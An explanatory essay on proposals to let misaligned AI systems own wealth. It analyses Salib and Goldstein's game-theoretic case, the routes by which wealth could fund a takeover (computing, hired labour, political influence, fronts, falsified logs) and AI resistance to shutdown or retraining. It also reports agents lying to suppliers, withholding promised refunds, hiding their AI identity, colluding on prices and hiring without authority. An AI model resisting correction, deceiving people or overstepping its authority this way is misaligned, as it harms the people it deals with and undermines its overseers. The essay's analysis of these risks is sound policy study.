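# Who Bears the Risk When Misaligned AIs Are Allowed to Accumulate Wealth

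## What does it mean to let a misaligned AI own wealth, and why would anyone propose it?

Some legal scholars and AI safety researchers have proposed letting artificial intelligence (AI) systems earn, own and spend money, even when their goals differ from those of the people around them. This is meant to keep humans safe, because an AI that can get part of what it pursues through trade has less reason to take it by force and has something to lose in a fight. The main objection is that the AI could use the money to pay for a fight against humans, and that most of the people who would lose that fight never agreed to the risk.

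Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, work out one version of the proposal in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review. They write that a ban on building dangerous AIs until researchers knew how to make them safe might be wise if it were feasible. But they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to such a ban, so they ask what the law should do if the dangerous systems arrive anyway.

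### Misaligned AI and private law rights

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or the public do not want. Having a goal here means acting in ways that tend to bring about one state of affairs rather than another, which does not require consciousness. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), a summary for general readers, Salib and Goldstein give the examples of a ruthless profit maximiser and a champion of a fringe ideology, but they think inscrutable goals that arise as by-products of training are more likely.

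An AI can end up misaligned because developers do not write a goal into the program. They reward the system during training when it does what they want, and many different goals can fit the same pattern of rewards. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Another AI was trained to collect apples in a world full of monsters, where shields were useful, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

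Private law rights are the rights to make enforceable contracts, to hold property and to bring basic tort claims (suits over wrongs such as damage to someone's belongings). Salib and Goldstein's argument depends mainly on contract rights, and the other two support them. A contract is worth little to an AI without property rights, because anyone may confiscate what it earns. Tort claims matter because if people could destroy an AI with impunity, their offers to it would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein rely on corporations as a precedent, since they already hold all of these rights.

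They take no firm position on political rights such as voting. They would deny AIs the rights to self-improvement, reproduction (which for software means copying) and comprehensive privacy, because each could make AIs much stronger or make their strength harder for people to judge.

### The present rule

An AI system today is, like other software, the property of whoever creates it. It has no legal rights or duties, so it cannot own anything, and some American states have also passed laws barring AI systems from owning property. The owner may copy, restrict, modify or delete the system at will, and the courts and police protect the owner against anyone who interferes.

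Salib and Goldstein explain how this affects bargains. If an AI does a job for an outsider in return for computing time, the outsider can withhold the computing time without penalty. If the outsider does provide it, the AI's owner may take it. The owner may also forbid the bargain and delete the AI if it disobeys, and may break any promise to share the proceeds with the AI.

### Three ways an AI could come to have wealth

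The phrase "letting AIs own wealth" covers arrangements that differ in who holds the money and in who decides to allow it.

A rights regime is a legal system in which AI systems hold private law rights in their own name. Any qualifying AI may trade with any willing person, and courts enforce the resulting agreements. Salib and Goldstein propose such a regime, which would require changing the law.

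In a deal, one developer promises to pay a particular AI for cooperating, with or without a change in the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* opens with a scenario set in March 2028. A developer has automated software engineering with its newest model and is preparing for a stronger successor, but its safety team cannot tell whether the current model is scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who run it. *Linkpost* (Buck, 2025), by one of the post's three authors, describes early schemers as AIs misaligned enough to conspire against people but too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. A takeover here means that an AI or group of AIs permanently removes humans' control over their own future. An early schemer may have no good alternative to revealing its misalignment and cooperating in return for payment, while an AI strong enough to take over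 would probably refuse. The hope is that cooperation from weaker systems will help developers prevent a takeover by later ones.

Present law would not enforce such a promise to an AI, so unless the law changes, a deal depends on the developer keeping its word. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that the parties can verifiably complete in the near term, so that little depends on human promises about the distant future.

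The remaining possibility is that an AI controls money in practice while a person or company holds the legal title, which requires neither a statute nor a developer's offer. A human accomplice might open an account and follow the AI's instructions, or a company's directors might do whatever their AI system recommends. Salib and Goldstein mention only in passing that a reasonably capable AI without rights could still gain resources by persuading people to help it and by making promises. This matters for any comparison, because AIs may still control money in a world that refuses them property.

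| Arrangement | Who holds title to the wealth | What secures the AI's claim | Who decides to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights regime | The AI | Courts | Lawmakers |
| Deal | The developer, a third party, or the AI if the law changes | The developer's word, or a court if the law changes | One developer |
| Control without title | A person or company | The titleholder's continued cooperation | The AI and whoever helps it |

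### The "state of nature"

Salib and Goldstein call the present legal position a state of nature because the law does not protect AIs. They argue that this pushes both humans and AIs towards conflict.

A developer has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain even a partly misaligned AI, because an AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by forty per cent is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goal after shutdown. Governments and much of the public would help the developer, so an AI that planned ahead would have to expect opposition from all of them.

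The article models the situation as a game in which two players, "AIs" and "humans", can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this could mean shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, because otherwise the opponent can strike back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to AIs, and the second is the payoff to humans.

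| | Humans attack | Humans do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs do not attack | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1000 each, although each would have got 3000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

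The result depends only on the order of the figures, which comes from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used; attacks consume resources; striking is better than waiting to be struck; and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein defend these as standard in the study of conflict between great powers. They also acknowledge that other games could represent the same situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore shows what follows if AIs and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence that they are.

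Threats of punishment would not help in this game, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right against deletion alone does little better. Suppose the law forbids developers to delete an AI but still lets them put it to work for their own ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1500 by obeying and the humans keep 3500. This keeps the peace because the AI would get only 1000 from war, and humans would get only 3000 from leaving the AI alone. But it works only because there is 5000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields 3999 instead, no division gives AIs more than 1000 and humans more than 3000, and the peace fails. Humans also lose whatever AIs gain from such a right, so an AI has grounds to expect that humans will withdraw it later.

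### How repeated trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein's solution begins with an ordinary sale. A seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both perform, each ends with 3. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps his money gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does just as well. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so neither trades and each stays at 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Contract law solves it by letting a court make the cheater pay, so that cheating brings 2, performing brings 3, and both sides perform.

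A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the claim. But they could sign small contracts that a court can enforce, such as a set amount of computing time for each vaccine design. Each sale is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack, but sales can be repeated and an attack happens once. After 1,667 rounds, the gains from trade total 5,001, more than the gain from attacking.

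| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0, 5000 | more than 5000, more than 5000 |

Unlike a right against deletion, trade between humans and AIs increases total value. Each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, so humans have their own reason to maintain the arrangement.

Peace and war are now both equilibria. If humans are going to attack, AIs still do better by attacking (1000) than by trading (0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other's help. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If continued trade is worth 6000 to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. At 10,000, that threshold falls to one in six. At barely more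 than 5000, it rises to near certainty. Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could take everything that a weak AI produces, so sharing it would mean giving up something they could have kept, which would make it a believable sign that they mean to cooperate.

The model also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say it would generally only raise the number of rounds required. This understates the problem, because if each round counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total value of endless trade has a ceiling. At 3 per round, that ceiling exceeds 5000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per round. This allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one round a day, but only about 3 per cent with one round a week.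 Larger gains per trade would raise the per-round limit in proportion. Peace through trade therefore requires gains that are large or frequent compared with the prize from an attack, and they may not be large or frequent enough for an impatient AI.

Salib and Goldstein state two further conditions: there must be no fixed last round, and people must still have something to sell. For the second, they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI short of computer chips, for example, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can save its chips for the work it values most.

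### Low-, moderate- and high-power AI

Whether any of this applies to a given AI depends on its strength relative to humans. Salib and Goldstein sort systems into three classes.

- Low-power AI is reliably controllable by humans, however much its goals conflict with theirs. An attack would be too likely to fail to be worth trying.
- Moderate-power AI can threaten humans, but only at some risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein picture capabilities roughly at human level, with wide margins in both directions.
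- High-power AI can overpower humans at almost no cost, and may need nothing that humans could sell.

On their account, rights make a difference only for moderate-power AIs. People can control a low-power system without offering it anything, and a high-power system has no reason to accept an offer. They therefore argue that people should grant rights by the time the first moderate-power AI arrives.

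It may be hard to tell when that date has come. Salib and Goldstein classify the AI systems of their day as low-power, citing GPT-4, a 2023 model that its developer could turn off instantly. In the same article, they report that in April 2026 the developer Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The ability to turn a system off is also weak evidence of control if the system can copy itself elsewhere or recruit human helpers, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to do these things is not truly low-power.

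### The objection

The objection to letting misaligned AIs own wealth has two parts. The first is that wealth could help them take over. An AI with money can buy computing power and data to improve itself, or weapons and political influence. A moderate-power AI that would face a real chance of defeat if it attacked now could instead trade peacefully for years, grow into a high-power AI, and attack when humans could no longer resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this sequence themselves and call the concern serious, but they conclude that giving AIs rights would on balance lower the danger.

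According to the objection, an AI's payoff from a successful attack and its chance of success both rise with its wealth. Their contract game cannot settle the matter because it holds both constant, with the payoff at 5000 no matter how many rounds of trade have come before.

The second part is who carries the risk. A bargain between an AI and a developer or customer needs only those two parties' agreement, but a takeover would harm everyone. Economists call harm to people outside a bargain a negative externality. The two-player game also hides this because it gives "humans" a single payoff, as if those who profit from the trade and those who would suffer from its failure were the same people. Five groups have different stakes.

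- Developers are the companies that train, own and run AI systems. They keep what their AIs earn under present law.
- The AIs themselves, misaligned ones included, gain the means to pursue their own goals.
- Trading partners are the people and firms that buy from AIs, sell to them or work for them.
- The wider public is everyone else now alive. They sign no contract with any AI, and a takeover would cost them as much as it cost the signatories.
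- Future people would inherit the result, and cannot agree to anything now.

Forbidding AIs to own property does not remove the second difficulty. Salib and Goldstein point out that when a developer shuts down a misaligned AI under today's rules, the developer gets the benefit while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. Those people did not agree to the risk either.

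## How could lawfully earned wealth help an AI take power later?

An AI that earns money lawfully could spend some of it on things that would improve its chances in a later conflict with humans, mainly computing power, hired labour, political influence and physical assets.

Most of these purchases, such as renting servers, hiring engineers and building a power plant, also have an ordinary commercial purpose, so a regulator who sees an AI make them learns little about what it intends. In a rights regime, the AI could lawfully make them unless a specific rule forbade it.

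### Computing power and research

An AI with money can rent computers from any willing company and pay for data and for research into better AI systems. Without money, it runs on the computers its owner assigns it, and can get more only if the owner agrees, somebody else helps, or it breaks into other people's machines. Extra computing power lets it do more paid work at once, and research may let it do work that pays better, so the spending can partly pay for itself. This route is the most relevant to the objection because, on Salib and Goldstein's account, rights would raise the total risk only if they let a moderate-power AI grow into a high-power one.

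Salib and Goldstein's proposed limit on self-improvement would probably have gaps. An AI could fund a human-run laboratory whose research suited it, or pay to train a separate system with the same goals, and a court might not count either as self-improvement.

Suppliers can see large purchases of computing power, which require specialised chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is harder for them to see how a customer uses it, since the same chips can serve the customer's own clients or train a new model. Salib and Goldstein suggest reporting duties modelled on those of public companies. AIs might have to log what they used computing power for, cooperate with monitoring, and hand over copies of their operating weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. An AI could falsify its own log to deceive the regulator, so the regulator would also need records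 from the suppliers.

### Hired labour

An AI without money can get human help only by finding sympathisers, deceiving people, or making promises that no court will enforce. If it can pay wages, it can recruit people who need a job and keep them for years. The workers do not have to share its goals, and may not even know what they are working towards, since an employer can divide a project so that each person sees only a part that looks harmless.

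AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already choose whom to hire. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, put one called Luna in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco, where the company is based. According to The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco*, Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. It advertised jobs on Indeed and Craigslist, interviewed candidates and picked two. Some candidates reportedly did not realise they were talking to an AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna admitted being an AI only under pressure, for example when candidates asked it to turn on its camera, and that it treated suppliers the same way.

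Hiring people gave Luna little power over them. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, one worker described his AI supervisor as "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

An authority looking for AI employers would probably start with payroll and tax records. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, so these records would list a company as the employer. A legal duty on AIs to identify themselves to workers and suppliers would make such arrangements easier to detect, at least among AIs that obeyed it.

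### Political influence

An AI without money can still write and argue if somebody gives it an audience. With money, it could also pay for advertising, lobbyists and research institutes, and keep up a campaign for years. Political spending could also weaken the controls on all the other routes to power. For example, an AI that faced a reporting duty or a ban on owning power stations could fund a campaign to repeal it.

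Lawmakers can grant economic rights without political ones. Salib and Goldstein note that states enforce the contracts of noncitizen immigrants but bar them from voting in many elections. They suggest that the law could forbid AIs from investing in political influence at all. Public registers of donations and lobbying would help expose an AI that broke such a rule, though it could still pass the money through human allies or associations it funded.

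Firms owned by AIs can gain political influence without spending money on politics. If they employ a large part of a town or pay a large part of a state's taxes, politicians there have a reason to protect them even if nobody asks, and this influence would not appear in any register of donations.

### Physical assets

An AI with property could own its data centre, the power station beside it and the factory that makes the spare parts, instead of depending on machines and electricity that other people own and can turn off. The law would also help it keep other people out.

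These assets would also make the AI less dependent on humans. With enough robots, for instance, it could maintain its own servers instead of paying people to do it. Weapons are the clearest example of a dangerous asset, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could prohibit AIs from investing in them.

Acquiring and running buildings and machines creates paperwork. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. The café also passed a government labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg. A power station or factory would face more checks than a café. But these officials check whether a building is safe and its staff are properly treated, and they have no reason to ask what the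 owner might do with it in ten years.

### How fast AI wealth could grow

How much of this an AI could afford depends on how quickly its wealth grows compared with everyone else's. Let *s* be the share of all wealth that AIs own, so that humans own 1 − *s*. The odds *s*/(1 − *s*) are then the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth. If AI wealth grows at a rate *gA* per year and human wealth at *gH*, the odds one year later are

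*s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 + *gA*)/(1 + *gH*)

and each further year multiplies them by (1 + *gA*)/(1 + *gH*) again. AIs own half of everything when the odds reach 1.

Suppose AIs start with 0.1% of all wealth. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is then 1 to 999, and it must grow 999-fold for AIs to hold half. If human wealth grows 5% a year and AI wealth grows 30%, the ratio rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.238. AIs then reach half in ln 999 / ln 1.238, or about 32 years. If AI wealth doubles every year, the factor is 2/1.05, or about 1.905, and AIs reach half in about 11 years.

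The table gives the number of years for other cases, with human wealth still growing at 5%.

| Yearly growth of AI wealth | Starting share 1% | Starting share 0.1% | Starting share 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 148 | 198 |
| 15% | 51 | 76 | 101 |
| 20% | 34 | 52 | 69 |
| 30% | 22 | 32 | 43 |
| 100% | 7 | 11 | 14 |

The growth rate matters more than the starting point. At 30% annual growth, starting with a tenth as much wealth delays the result by only about eleven years. The AI share of wealth also looks harmless for most of the period. If AIs start with 0.1% and their wealth grows at 30% a year, their share is 0.8% after ten years, 7% after twenty and 38% after thirty. A government that waited until AI wealth looked large would have lost most of its time to act.

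These calculations all use assumed rates. The growth rate of an AI's wealth depends on how much it earns for each dollar it owns, how much of that the state taxes, and how much of the rest it saves. Suppose an AI earns 40 cents a year for each dollar it owns, from work and investments together, and pays a quarter of that in tax. If it saves the rest, its wealth grows 30% a year and reaches half of all wealth in 32 years. If it spends half of its after-tax income, growth falls to 15% and the time rises to 76 years. If it saves all its after-tax income but tax takes half of what it earns, growth is 20% and the time is 52 years.

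An AI's saving rate depends on what it is trying to do. An AI that spends its income on its goals as it earns it gets the benefit that trade was supposed to provide, and its wealth grows slowly. An AI preparing for a takeover has a reason to save, but so does an AI that means no harm and wants to spend more later, so a high saving rate is a poor test of intentions.

High returns are harder to sustain as AIs' share of wealth rises. A small investor can sometimes double its money by finding a few neglected opportunities, but an investor that owns a third of the world's wealth has to earn its return from the whole economy. In the doubling case, total wealth would be growing by more than 50% a year by the time AIs owned half of it. To keep doubling their wealth, AIs would have to make the whole economy grow extraordinarily fast or take wealth from humans. If they sped up the economy, people who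 owned land and shares would probably gain too. With human wealth growing at 20% a year and AI wealth at 30%, AIs would take about 86 years to reach half.

A person can sell only their own labour, but an AI could spend its earnings on more computers, run more copies of itself, and sell the labour of all of them. Its income from work could therefore keep rising with its wealth. Without copying, that wealth would probably grow much more slowly. Salib and Goldstein warn that unsupervised copying could soon leave AIs outnumbering humans many times over.

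The formula also treats all AIs as one owner. If AIs with different goals held half of all wealth between them and competed with each other, no single AI would have half of the power. Copies of one system might find it easier to act together. There is little evidence on whether different systems would do the same, but Andon Labs ran a simulation in which three models from different developers managed competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

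Half of all wealth is only a convenient marker, because an AI with a much smaller share could be dangerous if it held the right assets, such as a large part of the world's computing power. A smaller share could also be dangerous because human wealth is divided among billions of people, who would have to agree on how to use it.

### What AI agents have earned so far

AI agents that run businesses have so far earned little, and many have lost money. Several of the published results come from simulations such as Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182,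 in a later competition between three models. The conditions differed, so the rise is only a rough sign of progress.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best of these results is less than a fifth of that. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 simulated machines to manage for 180 days, and four of the five agents did worse than a simple restocking rule.

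Real businesses run by AI agents have done no better on the whole. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office run by an agent called Claudius. The shop lost money in its first phase, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second, which used newer models and better tools. People still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and got the agent out of bad deals. Claudius and the second agent that managed it were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

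The Stockholm café began with a budget of more than $21,000. By May 2026 it had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, although the Associated Press notes that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Six months later it was still not profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café's revenue. An AI that had to pay for its own computing from such a business would lose wealth.

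Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a report by the local news site SFGATE that the San Francisco gift shop was also losing money fast by September 2026. The article also describes an earlier agent that ran a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal and went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock. An AI that people can so easily persuade to give up its money is unlikely to accumulate much.

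Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is far more optimistic about the vending machines. He told Lichtenberg he doubted humans could do much better, and predicted that AI could fully take over a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. These forecasts come from someone whose company builds such systems, and he accepts that agents do worse in cafés and shops than with vending machines.

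However, these losses are weak evidence about the long run. They come from general-purpose models running shops, and an AI that sold software or research might earn much more. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its mistakes because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends, a weakness that a misaligned AI might not share.

Nothing measured in these trials corresponds to the 30% and 100% growth rates. Even if Claude Opus 5's simulated $11,182 had been real money and had doubled every year, it would have taken more than 16 years to reach a billion dollars. Assuming that AIs start with 0.1% of all wealth skips most of that growth.

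### Agents that spend other people's money

Ordinary businesses can now give AI agents access to their accounts. Stripe, a payments company, lets agents check balances, pay invoices, move funds and convert currencies, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026). The business decides which accounts the agent can use and when a person must approve a payment. Vlad Stan, the only employee of Kubrio, a children's learning company, has an agent that reviews the company's account every morning. He plans to let it pay contractors, but will still approve each payment himself.

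PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a product from Ant International that lets agents move money under set permissions. Despite the article's title, the product is a business account. In an earlier article, *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), PYMNTS called it a mistake to assume that agents that spend for companies will need their own money.

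These products show that companies will let agents handle money, but they provide little evidence of what an agent would do with a fortune. Spending tests are also small in scale. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), for instance, covers payment decisions with small budgets and simulated sellers.

### Could a capable AI get the resources anyway?

Salib and Goldstein can answer part of the objection by pointing out that a capable AI might be able to gather resources without rights, through persuasion, promises or escape. On this view, if an AI needed only some extra money to become dangerous, refusing it property would not make the public safe.

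An AI without legal rights might accumulate much less wealth than one with them. An AI in hiding has to avoid its owner, the police and probably several governments. Few suppliers will knowingly deal with it, no court will make its debtors pay, and anyone who finds its money can take it. An AI with rights can trade openly with strangers and save for decades, and courts and police will protect what it owns.

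Salib and Goldstein's own account of why law matters supports this. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that people in small, close-knit communities settle disputes well without formal law. Salib and Goldstein reply that formal rules become vital when dealings are complex, widespread and between strangers, as they expect the economy of advanced AI to be. By the same reasoning, an AI without rights could do business only with the limited number of people who trusted it.

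Their main argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AIs could get resources anyway. They expect rights to allow many billions of agreements that present law blocks, and they rely on the gains from those agreements to make peace worth more to an AI than war. If an AI could get nearly as much without rights, having them would give it little new reason to keep the peace. If rights left it much better off, they would also add a lot to what it could spend on a takeover, unless it used up its gains as they came in or the law limited what it could buy.

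The claim is more convincing where an AI has a willing human partner. Luna and Mona chose staff and suppliers and together spent tens of thousands of dollars without owning anything, because Andon Labs let them act through its legal standing. Other companies could do the same. Stripe told The Paypers that single founders set up 63% of the standard American corporations formed through its incorporation service in the second quarter of 2026, and that many of these businesses rely on agents to run their operations. A founder who approved whatever the agent proposed would give it most of what a rights regime offers, including access to courts through the company. But the founder could change his mind or keep the money, and the AI would have no legal remedy.

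The business trials are weaker evidence about theft and escape, since Andon Labs and Anthropic gave the agents money and tools at the start. But they do show agents gaining resources dishonestly or exceeding their authority. In one vending simulation, according to the Associated Press, an agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. TechRadar describes a vending simulation in which the agents were told to maximise their final bank balance, so such conduct may reflect a crude instruction more than a hidden goal. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office, offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It backed down when another employee pointed this out.

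Breaking into other people's computers would take different skills from running a shop. Anthropic's Mythos model is good at exploiting security flaws, which is better evidence that an AI could do this than any result from a shop.

A ban on AI property would therefore leave AIs in control of some wealth. The amount would depend on how well developers kept their systems from escaping and whether governments could find the companies that had become fronts for an AI. An AI's wealth held through a front would be smaller and less secure than wealth it legally owned, but harder to detect, because the AI's name would not appear on the account.

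## Does letting AIs own wealth raise or lower the total risk?

Wealth would make a misaligned AI more dangerous in a conflict, but the income from trade might make it less willing to start one. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would usually lower the risk compared with what would happen if the law did not let AIs own wealth, which they think would be very dangerous.

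### Why rights might only prevent or delay a conflict

The argument concerns moderate-power AIs, since rights would change little for weaker or stronger ones. In the game without rights, a moderate-power AI does best by attacking, no matter what humans do, so Salib and Goldstein consider conflict "practically assured". Rights cannot make a near-certain conflict much more likely and can only prevent or delay it. Salib and Goldstein treat delay as the worst case.

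However, rights could make a later conflict harder for humans to win. Humans might have beaten the AI at the start, though at great cost, and might then have decided not to build another. If the AI trades peacefully until it is a high-power AI and then attacks, they have no hope of winning and no chance to learn from the mistake. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights raise the risk only if three conditions all hold:

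- The AI that receives rights is a moderate-power system.
- It can use those rights to increase its power meaningfully.
- Its power increases so much that it becomes a high-power AI, which no longer fears the cost of a conflict or gains anything from trade.

They expect rights to prevent conflicts more often than they produce this outcome, but they do not put numbers on either.

The last condition is too strict. If an AI's chance of victory rose from 30% to 60%, it would still run a serious risk of defeat and so remain a moderate-power AI, but a conflict with it would be twice as likely to end in a takeover. Salib and Goldstein can leave this case out because they expect a moderate-power AI with rights to keep the peace. But their game with rights has a second equilibrium in which both sides attack, so some chance of conflict remains.

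### Chance of conflict and chance of defeat

A simple formula separates the two effects:

risk of takeover = chance of conflict × chance that the AI wins

Suppose that without rights, conflict is certain and the AI would win 30% of the time. Refusing rights then carries a 30% risk of takeover. Now suppose that granting rights reduces the chance of conflict to 25%, but the AI grows strong enough in the meantime to win 95% of the time. The risk of takeover is then 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%. Granting rights is safer in this example, even though humans would almost certainly lose a conflict.

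If the chance of conflict without rights is only 20%, refusing rights carries a 6% risk of takeover (0.20 × 0.30). If granting rights still carries a 24% risk, it makes a takeover about four times as likely.

| Policy | Chance of conflict | Chance that the AI wins | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse rights, conflict certain | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Refuse rights, conflict unlikely | 20% | 30% | 6% |
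| Grant rights | 25% | 95% | about 24% |

All of these figures are invented. With the figures in the last row, refusing rights is riskier than granting them only if the chance of conflict without rights is above about 79%.

The 20% case assumes that rights make conflict slightly more likely. That assumption needs explaining, because rights are supposed to give an AI more to lose. If rights instead cut the chance of conflict by three quarters, as in the first case, from 20% to 5%, the risk would be 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%. Granting rights would then still be slightly safer than refusing them.

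The answer depends on why conflicts would happen in a rights regime. If they came from initial mistrust between humans and AIs, they should be rarer wherever the baseline is more peaceful. But some AIs might trade until they were strong enough to win easily, then attack. An AI that would not attack with a 30% chance of winning might attack with a 95% chance, so a peaceful baseline would not be evidence that rights were safe.

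Rights lower the total risk if they reduce the chance of conflict by a larger factor than they increase the AI's chance of victory. If rights raised the AI's chance of victory from 30% to 95%, a factor of about 3.2, they would have to cut the chance of conflict to less than a third of its baseline to lower the total risk.

The formula leaves out the harm done by wars that humans win. If such a war were a tenth as bad as a takeover, the expected harm from refusing rights when conflict was certain would be 0.37 of a takeover, compared with 0.24 from granting them. Counting this harm strengthens the case for granting rights when conflict is likely without them. If the chance of conflict were 20%, refusing would still be much better, at 0.07.

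### How likely is conflict without rights?

The case for AI rights depends heavily on the claim that conflict between humans and AIs is nearly certain without them. Salib and Goldstein derive this claim from a game whose payoffs they chose, and there have been no wars between humans and AIs to check it against.

The claim is also less alarming than it sounds because their broad definition of an attack includes a developer's routine retraining of a misaligned AI. Counting every retraining as a conflict may well make conflict almost certain, but AIs would lose most of these conflicts without a struggle. AIs could have a 30% chance of winning a serious struggle, but such struggles might be rare. The risk of takeover is 30% only if serious struggles are certain and AIs win 30% of them.

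An attack with a 30% chance of success will probably fail, so it makes sense for an AI only if its prospects are worse without one. Some misaligned AIs might do better by staying quiet. A developer may keep a useful model running for years without noticing that it is misaligned, and if an AI's goals partly overlap with the developer's, the model that replaces it might still advance some of them.

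Salib and Goldstein also say that conflict without AI rights would be "immediate" only in a loose sense. An AI that can still strike first may gain from taking time to plan. But developers regularly replace their models, so an AI that waits may lose its chance.

However, a single AI's chance of takeover understates the baseline risk if developers keep building new ones. If humans won the first conflict and then built another AI just as dangerous, they would face the 30% risk again. Over three such conflicts, the total risk would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Even a 6% risk from each AI would add up to about 46% over ten of them. The same arithmetic applies to a rights regime if each new AI brings a separate risk, so a fair comparison must cover the same period under both policies.

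### What is a delay worth?

If rights only postpone a conflict, people still gain years of peace, and researchers have more time to learn how to make AIs safe and to build defences. Suppose conflict is certain either way, but rights delay it by 20 years. If the AI's chance of victory is still 30% after the delay, people have gained 20 years of peace with no added risk, and they gain more if better defences have lowered that chance to 20%.

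If the AI's chance of victory rises to 95%, people get 20 years of peace in exchange for a risk 65 percentage points higher. That might be a good bargain for someone aged 80 but would be a terrible one for a child. Future people would get nothing from the peaceful years themselves and would be much less likely to exist or to control their own lives.

If an AI delays its attack, people could also lose a warning, since a failed attack by a weak AI would show everyone that the danger was real. Salib and Goldstein rely on such a warning when they consider whether rights granted to AIs early could prove impossible to withdraw. They expect that something very frightening, such as a failed takeover, would happen first, and that people would then unite to override those rights. But an AI that waits until it is likely to win may never make a failed attempt.

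### What each side can demand in peace

An AI's strength also affects how much it can demand without fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs compete for resources. A war would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives humans between 40% and 60%.

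Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the share of resources that war destroys. The AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Peace saves *d*, which the two sides can divide. The table shows the results when war destroys 20%.

| AI's chance of victory | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Humans keep in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 56% | 56% to 76% |
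| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 70% | 56% | 24% | 24% to 44% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |

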